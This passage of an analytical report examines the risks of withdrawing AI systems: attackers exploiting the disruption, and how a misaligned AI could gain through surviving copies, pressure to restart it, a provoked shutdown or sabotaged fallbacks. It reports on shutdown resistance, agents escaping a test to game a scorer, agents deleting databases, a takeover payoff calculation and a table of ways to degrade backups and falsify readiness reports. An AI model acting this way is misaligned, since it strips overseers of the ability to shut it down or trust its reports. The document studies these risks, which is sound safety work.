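Once inside a network, prepared attackers can wait for a good moment to strike. Bi.Zone found that intruders stayed hidden for about 40 days on average before locking the computers, and for up to six months in some cases. Sophos reports a median of three days for all the incidents it handled. The two firms have different customers, and a few very long intrusions can raise an average without changing a median. By either figure, a hospital that announces a shutdown two months ahead gives an intruder enough time to prepare.

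Staff may also mistake an attack for a side effect of the shutdown. If appointments vanish in the week after the scheduler stops, the obvious explanation is that someone lost them in the handover. Checking requires logs, the records that computers keep of who did what, and missing logs were among the most common problems Sophos found. Some firewalls, which control traffic in and out of a network, kept their logs for only seven days by default, and some for 24 hours. By the time the hospital has cleared its backlog and can spare someone to investigate, the evidence may be gone. Even large organisations with time to look can struggle to rule out an attack, as they did after the November 2026 outages.

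Attackers can also exploit a hurried recovery. Help Net Security's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026) notes that a business under pressure to resume work can restore its services before it knows whether the intruders have gone. The article describes a later Semperis survey of 1,200 security and IT professionals whose organisations had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. Of these organisations, 69% had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year. Rushed recoveries may have contributed, but an organisation with weak security would be likely to suffer several attacks anyway.

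### The 2016 attack on Kyiv's power supply

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, malicious software written to attack power grids shut down a substation belonging to Ukraine's grid operator, Ukrenergo. The attack cut power to a fifth of Kyiv's residents, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024). *CRASHOVERRIDE*, an analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, linked the attackers with high confidence to Sandworm, a hacking group tied to the Russian government.

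Slowik (2018) recounts in a conference presentation that Ukrenergo's staff switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. The outage lasted just over an hour. An attack on Ukraine's grid a year earlier had caused outages of up to six hours, so the attackers seemed to have done worse despite having better tools.

Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, later argued that the outage was only the first step, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. The software that cut the power contained a module for deleting files that the operators would need for recovery. The attackers also had a tool for disabling protective relays, which disconnect equipment when too much current flows through it. If the operators had restored power while the relays were disabled, a surge could have damaged transmission equipment, which might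 have taken months to repair or replace.

The last step failed because the tool contained errors. The attackers had also tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems, but reached fewer than they intended. Slowik accepts that the attack might not have caused physical damage even if everything had worked, because power grids have other safeguards. He inferred the attackers' purpose from what their software was built to do.

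If he is right, the attack depended on the operators trying to restore power. They switched to manual operation and restored it quickly, which was the right response to an ordinary outage and worked that night. With the relays disabled, the same response could have caused the damage. An attacker who knows how an organisation will cope without a system can plan for what its staff will do, which may be easier than defeating the system.

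Later attacks in Ukraine also came during or after other disruption. In 2022, hackers caused a power outage that coincided with mass missile strikes, and two days later they deleted data on the victim's office computers. The security company Mandiant, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the deletion caused additional damage and may have been meant to remove evidence.

More recently, intruders have studied how their targets recover. Ukrainian officials said in February 2026 that Russian hackers now focus on gathering intelligence to guide missile strikes, according to The Record's *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes* (2026). The hackers often quietly keep access to networks, track repair crews and try to learn how quickly the energy system recovers and where its spare parts come from. Ukraine tries to conceal this information.

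These claims come from one side in a war, though researchers at Google have also seen Sandworm shift from destruction to intelligence-gathering. The claims support the idea that states keep access to networks for later use and want to know how long recovery takes. They are weaker evidence that intruders in peacetime wait for a crisis before acting, because Ukraine was already in one. One official also said that Russia finds it much easier to destroy infrastructure with missiles, so a state with access to a network won't necessarily use it to cause an outage.

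### Why a shorter window may not be enough

Shortening the window protects better against opportunists than against prepared attackers. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a harmful event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose that the invented hospital normally suffers a serious attack once every five years on average, a hazard rate *h* of 1/260 per week. If the disruption multiplies this rate by *k*, the chance of at least one attack during a window of *T* weeks is

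1 − e^(−*khT*).

The chance is 2.3% in an ordinary six-week period, when *k* is 1, and 6.7% if *k* is 3 during the window. Three is roughly the ratio between quiet and working hours in Sophos's data, but it is only a placeholder here, since nobody has measured *k* for an AI shutdown. If *k* is 3 and the window is cut from six weeks to one, the chance falls to 1.1%.

If there is also a 5% chance that a prepared attacker is waiting for the shutdown and will strike as soon as it begins, the total chance of an attack is about 11% for the six-week window and 6% for the one-week window. Shortening the window removes most of the risk from opportunists but does not reduce the risk from the prepared attacker.

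Limiting the vulnerable period to a few hours could protect a hospital from an attacker who needs longer, but many attackers work fast. In cases that the security company Sophos handled, intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, a Microsoft system that controls who can use what on a network. If an attacker is already inside the network, searching for intruders before the shutdown helps more than keeping the period short.

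Prepared attackers may also be able to cause the shutdown. In a hypothetical example from Thapa and colleagues, an electricity company has an AI assistant that reads manuals and incident reports and advises its operators. An adversary tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe action. The danger in their example is that an operator follows the advice. But if the company notices and switches the assistant off, the adversary has chosen when the period of degraded operation begins.

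### When only the defenders give up AI

Losing AI is different from losing most other tools because an organisation's attackers may be using AI too. A hospital that switches off its AI can't stop attackers from using theirs.

How much this matters depends on what the hospital switches off. If it stops the triage system, any AI that protects the network keeps running, unless both rely on the same model or supplier. Some organisations would lose both. For example, when Anthropic withdrew two of its models in June 2026, people who used them for cyber-defence lost access.

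According to Semperis's director of crisis management, security teams have begun to use AI for some of the initial sorting of alerts, leaving the harder cases to people. Suppose a company's security software produces 1,000 alerts a day, an AI dismisses 950 of them, and four analysts check the other 50. If the company switches the AI off and each analyst can check 60 alerts a day, they will check 240 and leave 760 unchecked. If they pick alerts at random, an intrusion that sets off a single alert has a 76% chance of going unnoticed that day. Experienced analysts would do better than that, unless they had relied on the AI to choose alerts for years.

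Reports of how widely attackers use AI vary greatly. In Semperis's 2026 survey, 84% of victims said that their attackers had used it, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). Sophos's incident responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video that the recipient reported before it did any harm. Victims can rarely know how an attacker wrote an email, so many of the 84% must be guessing. Sophos counted only what it could prove, and says that it is nearly impossible to prove that an AI wrote a phishing message. Its cases also end in October 2025, so they are old by the standards of AI. The true share is probably well above Sophos's figure, but neither source shows how far above.

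Sophos thought that AI had given attackers more speed and volume. In an invented example, criminals send a company 100 convincing phishing messages a week without AI and 1,000 with it. The company's conventional filter stops 80% of them, and its AI filter stops 95%. If neither side uses AI, 20 messages a week reach the staff. If both do, 50 get through, and if only the company gives up AI, 200 do. The company is better off when neither side uses AI than when both do, but switching off its own AI doesn't stop the criminals from using theirs.

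If a supplier withdraws a model from everyone, attackers lose it too, but they can still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers and no supplier can switch off. Attackers then lose only the difference in capability between the withdrawn model and the best open-weight one. If the criminals in the example can send only 600 messages a week with the weaker model, 120 still reach the staff of a company with no AI filter. The difference may matter little for simple crimes. Inglis, who is also on Semperis's board, told CBS News that even low-level models now let people without technical skill carry out attacks. It would matter more for attacks that only the strongest models can help with.

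Defenders can also download open-weight models to replace the AI they have lost, but they will probably be slower to do so than criminals. A hospital, for example, has to test a new tool, train its staff and check that the tool doesn't leak patient data, while a criminal can try a new model the same afternoon and accept a few failures. If the hospital gave up AI because it no longer trusts the technology, it may not want a replacement. The imbalance is therefore larger when an organisation gives up all AI, including the AI that defends it, than when it withdraws one faulty product.

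### Why attackers may gain less than they hope

Disruption confuses attackers as well as defenders. An intruder who has spent 40 days studying a hospital knows how it works with the AI running. After the shutdown, different people approve the bookings, and the data the intruder wanted may be on paper. The attackers in Kyiv had a plan, controlled the timing and used specially written software, but still failed at the most ambitious part of the attack.

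Manual operation can also be harder to attack remotely. Nobody in another country can alter a whiteboard in an emergency department. The 2016 outage in Ukraine was short largely because operators could work by hand. However, a manual fallback usually relies on telephones and email, and the fraudsters who exploited the CrowdStrike failure used both. A hospital working on paper may therefore be more exposed to impersonation, even if it is safer from sabotage.

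Some organisations will be more alert than usual during a shutdown. The director can warn staff about false support calls, bring in extra people to watch the network and ask the supplier to use a single agreed number. Attackers who prefer to strike at night and on holidays are presumably avoiding this kind of attention. But the alertness may not last. A warning given on the first day will have less force in the fifth week, when staff are tired and have taken dozens of genuine calls from people they don't know.

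Switching an AI off can make an organisation safer. In a survey reported by CBS News, 44% of victims said that attackers had exploited their own AI systems, and a system that is off gives attackers one less way in. Semperis also warns that AI systems that act through other software need their own accounts, which attackers can take over. The hospital therefore gets this benefit only if someone closes the scheduler's accounts. If they stay open, an attacker can use them to move appointments in the scheduler's name when no one expects it to be doing anything.

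## What a misaligned AI could gain from the period

An AI system that is fully switched off can't take advantage of any weakness, such as tired hospital nurses or a network that few people are watching, but criminals can do so for as long as services are degraded.

A misaligned AI can gain from the period only if copies of it are still running, other AI systems share its aims, effects it set in motion continue, or people find the work so hard without it that they switch it back on.

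What counts as a gain depends on the system's aim. If a scheduler aims to fill every operating slot, the bookings it has already made can serve that aim while it is off. If it aims to score well on its own tasks, it benefits only if someone restarts it.

Nobody has yet observed a misaligned AI deliberately exploiting the weakened period after AI systems are switched off. The case for each condition therefore rests mostly on argument, with some indirect evidence from incidents other than AI withdrawals.

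### Copies that are still running

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that switching off one component may not stop the process it belongs to. Several instances of an AI may be running, and stopping one ends the activity only if the rest depend on it or someone stops them too. Engineers often add spare instances so that a service survives the failure of one machine, but these spares also make a dangerous process harder to interrupt.

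A surviving copy also needs access to the organisation that is in trouble. If the invented hospital drops its supplier, the supplier's model keeps working for banks and airlines, but those copies have no connection to the hospital's records. A forgotten test version on the hospital's own network or a second scheduler at an outlying clinic would be more worrying. Perez says that the developer, the organisation using the AI and the company that runs the computers can each stop only part of such a system.

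Finding every copy gets harder as the number of copies grows. If a search has a 95% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it has a 60% chance of finding them all if there are ten and less than a 1% chance if there are a hundred.

Any large organisation is quite likely to have ordinary copies of an AI system left over after switching it off. It is much less certain that one of these copies would be misaligned, have useful access and be able to exploit the disruption.

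### When an incomplete stop looks complete

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is good evidence of how hard it can be to notice active agents and work out where they are running, although nobody was withdrawing an AI at the time and the agents lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products.

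*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the core of the attack began on 8 July and the worst came between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the system's developer, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

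OpenAI staff began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July. The next day, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were dealing with the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. For a week after the attack peaked, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were the attackers.

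Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued past 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Someone watching only Hugging Face's servers could have concluded that the whole problem was over.

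OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a separate incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed. An organisation can therefore misjudge how much is running because the people in charge of the response lack information that others in the organisation already have.

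A hospital that had just switched off its AI systems would probably find the search harder, because its IT staff would already be busy. It might also have lost its best tool for the search, which is AI. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, which it could not have done if it had just switched all its AI off.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they could already produce by cheating. This finding relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drove their behaviour. The incident shows that active agents can go days without being located. It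 is not evidence that they would wait for a moment of weakness, because their apparent motive had nothing to do with exploiting a weakened organisation.

### Other systems that share its aims

The hospital might switch off every copy of its scheduler but still use other AI systems to order drugs and monitor the network. If the scheduler was misaligned, those systems may be too.

Developers often combine several safety techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) stress that how well this works depends on how correlated the failures are. The same reasoning applies to AI systems trained in similar ways. Suppose each of the hospital's two systems has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If the causes are independent, finding that the scheduler is misaligned leaves the chance for the drug-ordering system at 5%. If half of each system's risk comes from a shared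 flaw, the same finding raises that chance to about 51%.

Even so, two misaligned systems might have different aims. The scheduler might overfill the operating theatres while the drug-ordering system understates its costs, and neither would benefit from the other's success. Two copies of the same model are more likely to have compatible aims than two systems from different companies. But systems with unrelated aims could still exploit the same disruption separately.

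### Christiano's correlated failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how many AI systems might fail together. He argued that training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving, some of which may involve seeking influence, and keeps those that perform well. Performing well is a good way to gain influence, so an influence-seeking system would score as highly as one that did what its developers intended.

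As long as people could recover from a failure, an influence-seeking system would do best by being useful and appearing harmless. Society would increasingly depend on such systems. A system might occasionally fail badly, but if people are good at fixing small failures, there may never be a medium-sized failure alarming enough to justify an expensive response.

Eventually, people would be unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once. From that point, a system can gain more from having influence after such a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

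Christiano expects the first failure that people can't recover from to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock could also start the failures. A few systems would malfunction, making the disturbance larger and pushing other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained for. Frightened people would make further mistakes. Unlike after an ordinary accident, people would be left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

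A large withdrawal of AI would share some features with Christiano's examples, though it is not one of them. People would have less capacity to recover, and any AI still running would face unfamiliar conditions.

Suppose a misaligned AI values continued cooperation at 10, taking control at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It does better by cooperating unless its chance of taking control is above 10%. If that chance is 2% in normal times and 15% in the degraded period after a shutdown, the AI does better by cooperating in normal times but by attempting to take control during that period.

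The withdrawal can also leave the system with less to lose. If it is due to be switched off next, cooperation may be worth only 1 to it, and any chance of success above 1% is enough to make acting worthwhile. Announcing that AI systems will be switched off one after another could therefore give the later ones a stronger reason to act, if they are misaligned and able to plan this way.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's fear does not fit the existing research on agency failures, where someone hired to act for another person serves their own interests instead. People routinely hire lawyers and fund managers who know far more than they do, and they lose something by it, but rarely everything, because the people they hire have competitors and can be sued.

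This is a serious objection to the idea that more capable agents inevitably take over, but it is less convincing about a period in which the usual restraints have stopped working. Lawyers also don't all come from one training process, so they are unlikely to share a hidden flaw. The disagreement depends largely on whether competition and punishment would still restrain AI systems during a crisis, which research on human agents in ordinary times can't settle.

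AI systems running different parts of society might also fight rather than cooperate, as the LessWrong discussion page *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"* notes. Richard Ngo and Wei Dai raised this possibility in comments. If the systems fought, perhaps no single one would end up in control, but people could still be badly hurt.

Christiano's argument about timing is stronger than his premise that influence-seeking systems will exist. He finds it very plausible that they would arise by default, but says he does not know how often. He also assumes that AI spreads widely through the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly capable, which he considers less likely the faster AI advances. The accidental part of his scenario needs fewer assumptions, because automated systems can make a crisis worse without seeking influence. In the 2010 flash crash, automated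 traders worsened a disturbance by reacting to the same shock.

### Effects that continue without it

Perez notes that a halted AI system leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people and other systems may already have acted on its outputs.

Suppose the invented hospital's scheduler leaves 1,000 pending instructions, including bookings, supply orders and messages to other clinics. Clerks who can check 50 a day will need 20 working days to finish. Many instructions will take effect before anyone looks at them, unless the clerks start with the most urgent or the hospital can suspend the whole list.

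A system that acts in the world will almost certainly have some effects that outlast it, whether or not it is misaligned. It is less likely that these effects would help a misaligned AI, because they would have to serve its aims without adjustment while people changed their routines and cancelled whatever looked wrong. A standing order for the wrong drugs might go unnoticed for a month, but a plan with many steps would probably fail as soon as somebody did something unexpected. Damage to the fallback, by contrast, can make the shutdown itself more harmful without further action by the AI.

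### Pressure to switch it back on

Hardship can lead people to restart a misaligned AI even if no copy is running, no other system shares its aims, and nothing it started is still under way. This requires only a stored copy of the model and someone with the authority to start it.

A copy of the AI will usually remain in storage after the shutdown, because investigators need one to find out what went wrong and the supplier probably has the original. The supplier also loses revenue while the AI is off, so it has a reason to press for a restart.

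The misaligned AI benefits from a restart only if it still has the same aims, which it won't if engineers find and correct the problem first. But the pressure to restart is likely to be greatest early on, when investigators know least. In the invented hospital, scheduled work falls from 200 cases a day to 120 in the first weeks. Everyone can see that loss, but nobody can identify the women with chest pain whom the system would have ranked too low, because the shutdown protected them.

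Suppose an investigation takes eight weeks, and each week the director has a 10% chance of giving in and restarting the system unchanged. The chance that she does so before the investigation ends is 57%. If a better fallback cuts the weekly chance to 2%, the total falls to 15%. Both weekly figures are invented to illustrate why moderate pressure can matter if an investigation is slow.

The director may also restart the system because investigators have found nothing wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is misaligned, and the investigation would detect a misaligned system half the time. If investigators find nothing, her estimate should fall to about 11%. If the investigation would detect a misaligned system only one time in ten, her estimate should fall only to about 18%. Sienicki and Sienicki note that tests can miss behaviour that appears only outside the test conditions.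 A director with hundreds of angry patients may still treat a clean result as sufficient reason to restart.

Sometimes people fix a problem before they switch an AI back on, but it may not be the problem that matters most. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models in June 2026, it was concerned about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, not about misalignment. Perez reports that access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier (a program that sorts requests) to block the bypass. But a filter like this doesn't change a model's aims. If users withdraw a misaligned AI because of a visible fault and repair only that fault, it returns with the same aims.

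Staff can also restart an AI without permission. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose sharply. A booking clerk who can't keep up might similarly use the banned scheduler through another clinic's account. If the system is misaligned, this could be worse than an official restart, because the people responsible for monitoring it would think it was off.

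A restarted AI could even have more authority than it had before the shutdown. Suppose the bank with 680 payments waiting for review brings back its fraud system. Its staff are exhausted, so the manager lets the system approve small payments without a human check until the queue is gone. If nobody remembers to remove that permission, a misaligned system could go on approving small payments unchecked.

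A misaligned AI could gain from this period without planning to. If ten hospitals switch off ten different faulty systems, the hospitals that suffer most will tend to restart theirs first. After a month, the systems back in use will mostly be the ones their hospitals depended on most, whatever the systems' aims. Systems of the kind Christiano describes would benefit from this, since they would have spent years making themselves useful.

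An AI that could plan might deliberately increase this dependence, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the increase was deliberate. A scheduler that takes over one more task every month makes the next shutdown more disruptive, whether the scheduler is misaligned or just well designed.

The director also has strong reasons not to give in. If the AI has already done something plainly dangerous, she will probably tolerate many cancelled operations before restarting it, and a regulator may forbid her to restart it at all. She may be able to buy a system from another supplier. The pressure should also ease as staff get back into practice, so a hospital that gets through the first month may no longer need the old system badly enough to take the risk.

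Pressure to restart is still the most plausible of the four ways a misaligned AI could gain, because it relies on ordinary human behaviour. People face much the same pressure when they restore their computers after a cyberattack before they know whether the intruders have gone. This pressure is most dangerous where the hardship is severe, there is no substitute for the AI and the evidence of misalignment is ambiguous. However, the evidence for this pressure comes from ordinary cyberattacks and from AI that people withdrew for other reasons. People might be more cautious with an AI they seriously suspected of being misaligned.

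### A stop that the AI provokes

If hardship can lead people to switch an AI back on, a misaligned AI might try to cause its own shutdown when losing it would do the most harm. For example, the scheduler could start double-booking operating theatres at the beginning of a flu epidemic. The director switches it off, the hospital can't cope, and within a week the system is running again. After that, she may hesitate to switch it off the next time it does something wrong.

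Theory gives some support to the idea that an AI might seek a shutdown. Perez describes theorems by Elliott Thornley showing that agents that meet modest-seeming conditions often try to prevent someone from pressing their shutdown button, and in some cases try to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a system that learns from rewards can learn either to avoid interruptions or to seek them. But these results don't show that a system would seek a shutdown to exploit what happens afterwards. It might seek one just because interruptions went along with higher rewards in training.

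Deliberately provoking a shutdown would be risky. The plan would work only if people switched the AI off instead of correcting it, then struggled without it, and then restarted it unchanged. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the plan works about a third of the time. Otherwise, the AI may stay off for good or come back with different aims. An AI already in a good position has little reason to take that risk, though one about to be replaced has less to lose. The risk is also smaller if other copies with the same aims will keep running regardless.

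A human attacker is more likely than a misaligned AI to provoke a shutdown, since people outside the system lose nothing when it stops. Either kind of provocation would be hard to identify from the timing alone, because an epidemic brings unusual patients and demand, the conditions in which an ordinary AI is most likely to go wrong by accident.

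## Sabotage of backups and fallback procedures before a shutdown

A misaligned AI could make its own shutdown painful by letting the fallback decay beforehand. This is slower than causing trouble during a flu epidemic, which is risky, but it would make a shutdown painful at any time of year. The AI would not have to touch its off switch or disobey anyone.

Suppose the invented hospital's scheduler has a fault, and the director would accept up to 2,000 cancelled cases to get rid of it. With a good fallback, the hospital handles 160 scheduled cases a day instead of 200 and cancels 1,200 over 30 days, so she switches the scheduler off. With a neglected fallback, it handles only 120 a day and cancels 2,400, so she keeps the scheduler running even though the fault is just as bad.

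*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats this as a loophole in the usual idea of a controllable AI. Suppose an AI always shuts down when told to, and the person in charge asks for a shutdown whenever she expects stopping to be better than continuing. The AI can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because she will then have no reason to ask. To close the loophole, the paper adds a requirement called *caution*: the expected value to people of the outcome after a shutdown must be at least zero, where zero is a neutral level. A scheduler that has weakened the hospital's fallback could fail this test even if it obeys every instruction.

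### Why an AI might act to keep running

The idea that machines might avoid shutdown is often traced to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he argued that any efficient system with a goal will tend to improve its efficiency, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to.

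The argument depends on the system pursuing its goal consistently and being able to do more towards it by staying on. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that staying on does not always help, because the task may be finished or another system may be able to take over. If a scheduler's aim is for patients to get appointments, whoever books them, a good fallback serves that aim. The scheduler has a stronger incentive to weaken the fallback if only its own bookings count towards its aim.

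In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) makes the argument precise with three theorems. He imagines an AI that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. According to one theorem, if the AI prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, it will reliably make a press less likely. The theorem assumes that the AI plans at least one step ahead and prefers a better chance of an outcome it likes. Its preferences must be consistent and must not depend on which other options are available, and it must not mind swapping between outcomes it likes equally. It must also care only about results, and so have no objection to interfering with the button in itself.

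Another theorem explains why a useful AI would rarely be indifferent to the button. Suppose an AI can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, so there are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the AI prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, and can compare any two runs, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of those pairs.

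Thornley's theorem about patience is the most relevant to fallbacks. Under this theorem, an AI that will accept a loss now for a larger gain later will sometimes also accept a loss now to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button later. In Thornley's example, an AI that would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one will give up the 50 if doing so prevents a shutdown and lets it discover the 101. Weakening a fallback is similar because it takes effort now and benefits the AI only when someone considers a shutdown. But Thornley's theorems are about shutdown buttons, so applying them to fallbacks requires the further assumption that the AI expects a worse fallback to make people less willing to press the button.

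Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this reasoning overlooks how a request to stop can change what an AI prefers. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An AI asked to shut down likewise learns that people expect a bad outcome, and if it cares about their wishes, it may then prefer to stop. He also thinks failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

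This objection offers more reassurance that an AI will obey a shutdown request than that the fallbacks will work, because a fallback can decay for months before anyone makes the request. Under Thorstad's own definition of the problem, an AI must shut down on request and must not try to prevent the request. The hospital can easily test whether its scheduler stops when told to, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether the scheduler has been making staff less likely to give that instruction.

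### Damage, neglect and advice

An AI can weaken a fallback by damaging it, failing to maintain it, or recommending cuts that people then make. The table gives examples for the invented hospital.

| Part of the fallback | Active damage | Neglect | Advice that sounds sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | The AI deletes or alters them | A nightly copy fails and the AI doesn't report it | Keep copies for a week instead of three months |
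| Written procedures | The AI changes a step | The paper triage form still lists a closed ward | Retire a manual that nobody has opened for a year |
| Alternative suppliers | The AI breaks the link to a rival's system | A standby contract lapses | Stop paying for a service the hospital never uses |
| Staff numbers and skills | The AI keeps trained staff off the shifts where they would practise | Nobody arranges practice | Don't replace clerks who retire |
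| Reports of readiness | The AI records a failed test as a pass | Last year's result goes into this year's report | Test once a year instead of every month |

An AI can neglect backups and fallback procedures even if it has no preference for staying on. One proposal for making an AI accept shutdown is to give it extra reward when someone tells it to stop, so that it loses nothing by stopping. Carey and Everitt note that such an AI may have no incentive to preserve equipment that people use only during a shutdown. The same reasoning applies to fallbacks. A scheduler that is indifferent to being switched off may let the nightly backup fail because it gets no reward for keeping the backup working.

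An AI system's advice is harder to recognise as a problem because people still make the decision. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one form of shutdown avoidance in which a model argues against replacing itself or another AI tool. It may cite the risks of the transition, the money already spent or the loss of institutional memory, all of which can be real problems. Advice to cut spare capacity comes earlier, when nobody is thinking about a shutdown, and is also attractive because it saves money.

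### Why the causes are hard to tell apart

An AI can recommend dropping a backup because that is sensible or because it serves the AI's own interests. Suppose a standby supplier costs a hospital £200,000 a year and would save it £3 million if its AI scheduler had to be switched off. If the chance of that is 5% a year, the standby contract is worth £150,000 a year and the hospital should drop it. At 10%, it is worth £300,000 and the hospital should keep it. Nobody knows the true chance, so an AI that supplies the estimate can determine the decision without saying anything obviously false.

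A single recommendation to drop a backup reveals little about a scheduler's motive. Suppose one scheduler in a hundred is trying to make itself indispensable, and that such schedulers recommend dropping the standby supplier 90% of the time, while ordinary ones that aim to save money do so 60% of the time. A director who hears this recommendation should raise her estimate that her scheduler is trying to make itself indispensable from 1% to only 1.5%. A long run of similar recommendations wouldn't settle the matter either, because an ordinary scheduler told to cut costs will keep recommending cuts.

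If misalignment is rare, even active damage usually has an innocent explanation. To use invented figures, if the self-serving scheduler has a 5% chance of deleting the backups in a given year, and an ordinary one has a 0.5% chance of doing so by mistake, a deletion raises the director's estimate that the scheduler is self-serving from 1% to only about 9%.

One way to test an AI's advice is to change which system would be replaced. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark called TBSP, in which models judge whether to upgrade from one piece of software to another. Each model judges the case once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. If it invents switching costs in the first role but dismisses the same costs in the second, its advice is biased. The hospital could similarly ask its scheduler whether to keep a standby for a rival's product. This would catch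 inconsistent advice, but not an AI that gives the same bad advice in both roles or recognises the test.

### Evidence from AI systems

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an AI weakening a fallback to avoid its own shutdown. The closest evidence is of AI systems resisting shutdown directly and of AI agents deleting data for other reasons.

In experiments, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, and in some conditions they did so very often. Thorstad describes a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers in which clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. This suggests that some of the resistance came from confusion about what people wanted.

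Other tests have found lower rates of related behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) found actions such as resisting shutdown or acquiring resources against instructions in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rate was 15.7 percentage points higher when a model had no legitimate way to finish its task. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, 2026) had seven models administer computer systems and found little spontaneous power-seeking, a category that included self-preservation. However, *AM-Bench* (2026), which had only 35 scenarios, found that threats to a model's own continuity or goals tended to produce more misbehaviour than other threats.

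These rates measure different things, so it would be wrong to average them. A short test is also unlikely to catch an AI that lets a fallback decay over months. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15* reports the UK AI Security Institute's criticism that some studies of scheming AI rely on anecdotes from unrealistic settings and lack control conditions. There is fairly good evidence that models can resist shutdown, but weak evidence about how often they would do so in ordinary use, and even weaker evidence about whether they would sabotage a fallback.

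Anthropic has reported cases closer to false reports of readiness, in which AI agents in high-stakes simulations covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The company stresses that these were not real incidents, but they suggest a reason not to let an AI keep the only record of whether its own replacement works.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on system changes. According to Fortune (2025), it erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

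In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had run into mismatched login details in a test environment and used an access token with broad permissions.

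In another case, an agent deleted the whole production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The hosting company restored the data within 24 hours (TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

None of these cases showed an intention to avoid shutdown. The OECD and TechRepublic describe the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions as mistakes, and the Replit agent's breach of the freeze does not reveal a motive. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but this is weak evidence of its motive because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that companies often publish too little about an incident for outsiders to interpret it easily.

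The founder of PocketOS blamed the systems around the agent more than the model. The cloud provider stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, and a single command could delete both without confirmation (TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*). Commenting on other incidents, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that talk of AI "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions behind them. The deletions are good evidence that an agent with ordinary access can destroy a system and its fallback together, but not that it would want to.

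### Criminals who attack backups

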